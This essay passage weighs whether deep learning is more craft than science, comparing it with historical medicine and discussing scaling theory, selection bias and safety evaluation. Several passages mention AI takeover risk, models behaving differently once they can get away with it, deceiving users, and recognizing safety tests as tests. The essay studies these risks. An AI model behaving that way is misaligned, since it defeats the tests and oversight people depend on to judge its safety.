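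The engineer's answer is good enough for moles, because a laboratory can examine 100 moles that scored 73% and check whether about 73 are malignant. The answer is less convincing for SmartCredit, the imaginary bank program from the same book. The bank refuses loans to people with low scores, so it never finds out whether they would have repaid, just as the doctor who treats every patient never finds out who would have recovered anyway. Its default rate could look excellent even if it turned away thousands of reliable borrowers. The bank could find out by lending to a random sample of the people it would normally reject. It would not need a theory of meaning to do this, but it would have to accept some losses.

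### When a second attempt is expensive or impossible

The speed that Donoho describes applies to small experiments. He wrote in 2023 that the leading companies were training models on budgets of hundreds of millions of dollars a year, far beyond any university's means, and that most of them often did not share their data or models. A controlled comparison at full size would require a second run as expensive as the first. Engineers therefore mostly compare methods on small models and assume that the results will carry over to larger ones. Sometimes they do not. Zhao and colleagues found that HybridNorm helped a model with 1.2 billion weights but broke down at 3 billion.

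Theory has begun to help here. Simon and colleagues explain how engineers can choose a learning rate for a large network by writing it as

learning rate = η₀ × width^c

The width is the number of units in a layer. Engineers find η₀ by experiment, and theory supplies the exponent c. If c is −1, for example, a network 16 times as wide needs a learning rate one sixteenth as large. To find the right exponents, theorists studied networks of unlimited width. Some exponents make training diverge or stop. Among the rest, one kind freezes the features that the network uses to describe its input, and another lets the network keep learning them. With the second kind, the best η₀ stayed nearly constant as researchers trained wider Transformers, so an engineer could find it on a narrow one, using less compute. The theory covers only a few settings, however, and engineers still have to guess whether most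 other choices will work at full size.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a more alarming argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which has a chapter called "An Alchemy, Not a Science". They are less concerned with whether AI systems work than with the plans for keeping very capable ones under control. Because trial and error requires somebody to survive the errors, they argue, the developers of an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone would have to control it on the first attempt, using methods they had tried only on weaker systems.

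Medical history supports part of this. Doctors learned from the CRASH trial because its monitoring committee could stop it, but the steroid group still had about 160 more deaths. Medical history also shows that confident experts can be wrong about a treatment for generations. It cannot show that a future AI system would try to kill people or be able to. Nor does it settle whether lessons from weaker models would carry over to stronger ones, which is probably the main point in dispute. If dangerous behaviour appears first in milder forms, developers will have failures to learn from. But if a model behaves differently only once it can get away with it, a good record with weaker models is poor evidence that a stronger one is safe, just as a drug's success in mild cases is poor evidence that it will work in severe ones.

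### Two lists of chosen examples

LeCun listed the telescope, the steam engine, the airplane, radio and the computer as inventions that came before their theories. Critics of deep learning cite bloodletting and mercury. Both chose their examples by outcome, LeCun for success and the critics for failure.

Suppose people had tried 1,000 practices without understanding them. LeCun could find five famous successes whether 950 of the practices worked or only 50 did, so such a list is almost no evidence for either case. The same is true of a list of five failures. This report began with treatments that failed, so it cannot be used to estimate how often trusted practices fail either.

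To estimate how often practices fail, someone would have to choose which ones to count before knowing the results, for example by taking every treatment in an old textbook or every method presented at one conference. The closest evidence so far comes from the medical reviews in which about a quarter of tested practices failed, and the two studies in which most changes to the Transformer brought no clear gain. These are only rough guides because researchers chose what to test. The failures also differ in severity, since a method that adds nothing is a much smaller problem than a treatment that kills.

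Simon and colleagues use the steam engine and the airplane to suggest that a theory of deep learning will follow the technology. They give no examples of crafts that never acquired a theory. A theory can also overturn the beliefs that came before it. Rahimi said in his talk, which Cappelen and Dever quote, that the physics and chemistry of the 1700s required people to abandon most of the alchemists' theories.

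Even the success of neural networks may be partly due to selection. AlexNet won the ImageNet competition in 2012, and companies then spent billions of dollars improving similar systems. Donoho suspects that other methods would have improved similarly with the same investment, and cites later work on more mathematically coherent designs that could have matched AlexNet's result. Nobody can rerun the decade to check. The possibility weakens the inference that neural networks must have been the best choice because they won, though it does not cast doubt on whether they work.

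### Five conditions for trusting a record

A record of success deserves more trust if failures show up quickly and people compare the method with a fair alternative, measure the outcome they care about, and record the failures. It also deserves more trust if someone without a stake in the result has tested the method. Bloodletting did badly on most of these. A patient's death was quick and obvious, but for centuries few doctors compared bled patients with an unbled group or counted the dead.

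Deep learning does well or badly depending on what people use it for:

| Condition | Accuracy on a fixed task | Training recipes at the largest scale | Methods meant to make models safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick feedback | Hours to weeks | Slow and expensive | Quick for obvious misbehaviour, slow for rare or gradual harm |
| Fair comparison | Easy, if both methods get equal tuning | Mostly on smaller models | Possible in experiments, harder after release |
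| Direct outcome | Yes, if users need that exact task | Often a stand-in, such as prediction error | Behaviour in tests stands in for behaviour in use |
| Recorded failures | Often unpublished | Mostly known only inside companies | Some published incidents, but no complete count |
| Independent testers | Many | Very few | Some, often with limited access |

The medical comparison is weakest for accuracy on a fixed task. A useless component can still get credit for a good result, but other researchers can remove it and see whether accuracy drops. Such mistakes are harder to find at the largest scale, though the usual result is wasted computing power.

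Methods meant to make models safe are the closest to medicine, because a serious failure may be rare and the people it harms may not know the cause. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 10,000. A tester who reads 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance (0.9999^1000) of finding nothing wrong. If the public has ten million conversations with the model each day, about 1,000 of them will contain dangerous advice. Doctors had the same difficulty with teething powders, which seemed harmless to anyone who had seen only a hundred babies take them.

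Safety researchers have one advantage that doctors lacked. They can deliberately train a model to misbehave and then try several remedies on identical copies, much as MacDiarmid and colleagues did, whereas nobody may infect people with syphilis to test whether mercury cures it. However, it is hard to know whether a model made harmful on purpose resembles one that becomes harmful by accident.

### Whether theory is the missing safeguard

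Humoral theory did not protect doctors from error, because they could make it fit almost any result. Simon and colleagues claim that a theory with testable predictions is emerging for deep learning, and propose to call it "learning mechanics". It would describe how a network changes during training, much as mechanics in physics describes how objects move.

Their evidence includes simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly, and simple laws that hold for large ones. They also point to behaviour that very different systems share. For example, image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures if they start from the same random noise. This suggests that some results depend more on the data than on design details, which would make a general theory easier to find. Large networks also seem to represent their data in similar ways, though recent work shows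 that the similarity depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

One of their open problems would be a good test of any such theory. As engineers enlarge a network, its error falls roughly as

error ∝ N^(−α)

where N is the number of weights. If α is 0.1, doubling the network cuts the error by about 7%. At present engineers have to measure α by training networks of several sizes. A real theory should be able to predict it from the data and the design, but none can yet do so across realistic cases. Simon and colleagues expect to see problems like this solved within a decade, and meanwhile accept that the training of large models "remains more alchemy than science".

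Simon and colleagues respond to critics who say that researchers have looked for a theory for decades without finding one. They reply that there were no large, successful networks to study until recently. They agree with another objection, that theorists understand only very simple networks, but point to partial theories that are already useful, such as the one for learning rates. Windows on Theory also defends starting with simple cases, and argues that it can be sensible to begin exploring an unfamiliar subject with the parts that are easiest to study.

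Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, doubt that theorists always choose the right puzzles to study. One popular puzzle is "grokking", in which a network memorizes its training examples and learns to handle new ones only much later. Another is "double descent", in which a network's error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as the network grows. Grokking appears mainly with small artificial datasets, and engineers' usual precautions tend to prevent double descent. Yet the papers that introduced these two puzzles and a third had more than 7,000 citations between them by June 2025. Jeffares and van der Schaar think such puzzles are useful for testing broad theories, but see little value in explaining each one separately.

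Researchers disagree about how much they already understand about deep learning. In the 2023 collection by Goldblum and colleagues, Zachary Lipton says that theory has not caught up with the deep learning of 2014. Andrew Gordon Wilson replies that many supposed mysteries have explanations, and that the real problem is a failure to acknowledge them. Preetum Nakkiran takes the practical success of engineers' intuitions as a sign of partial understanding, but Benjamin Rush could have said the same about his own intuitions. Nakkiran is more persuasive when he says that engineers can predict what a small change to a network will do, because anyone can check such a prediction.

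Lipton also questions whether older methods were ever as well understood as people remember. Theorists could explain how a simple program learned from the features engineers gave it, such as measurements of the edges in a picture. But performance depended mostly on choosing good features, and nobody had a theory of that. Deep networks learn their own features, which may have made this old gap in understanding more visible.

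For safety, the most serious objection is that a theory of training may not explain the behaviour people worry about. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, research on the internal workings of trained networks to biology, and the study of a model's goals and personality to psychology. They acknowledge that their theory is farthest from psychology. Engineers could use it to train a large network without wasting a run long before anyone could use it to predict whether the network will deceive its users. Simon and colleagues hope to connect the theory to psychology by giving the "biology" firmer foundations, but that research still relies largely on human judgement.

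Max Welling, another contributor to the 2023 collection, does not think people need to understand every part of a model if they can certify it for a particular use. He points out that he boards airplanes without knowing how their software works. Passengers can reasonably do this because crashes are hard to hide and people outside the airline investigate them. A certificate for a language model would have to rely largely on safety tests, which the model may recognize as tests.
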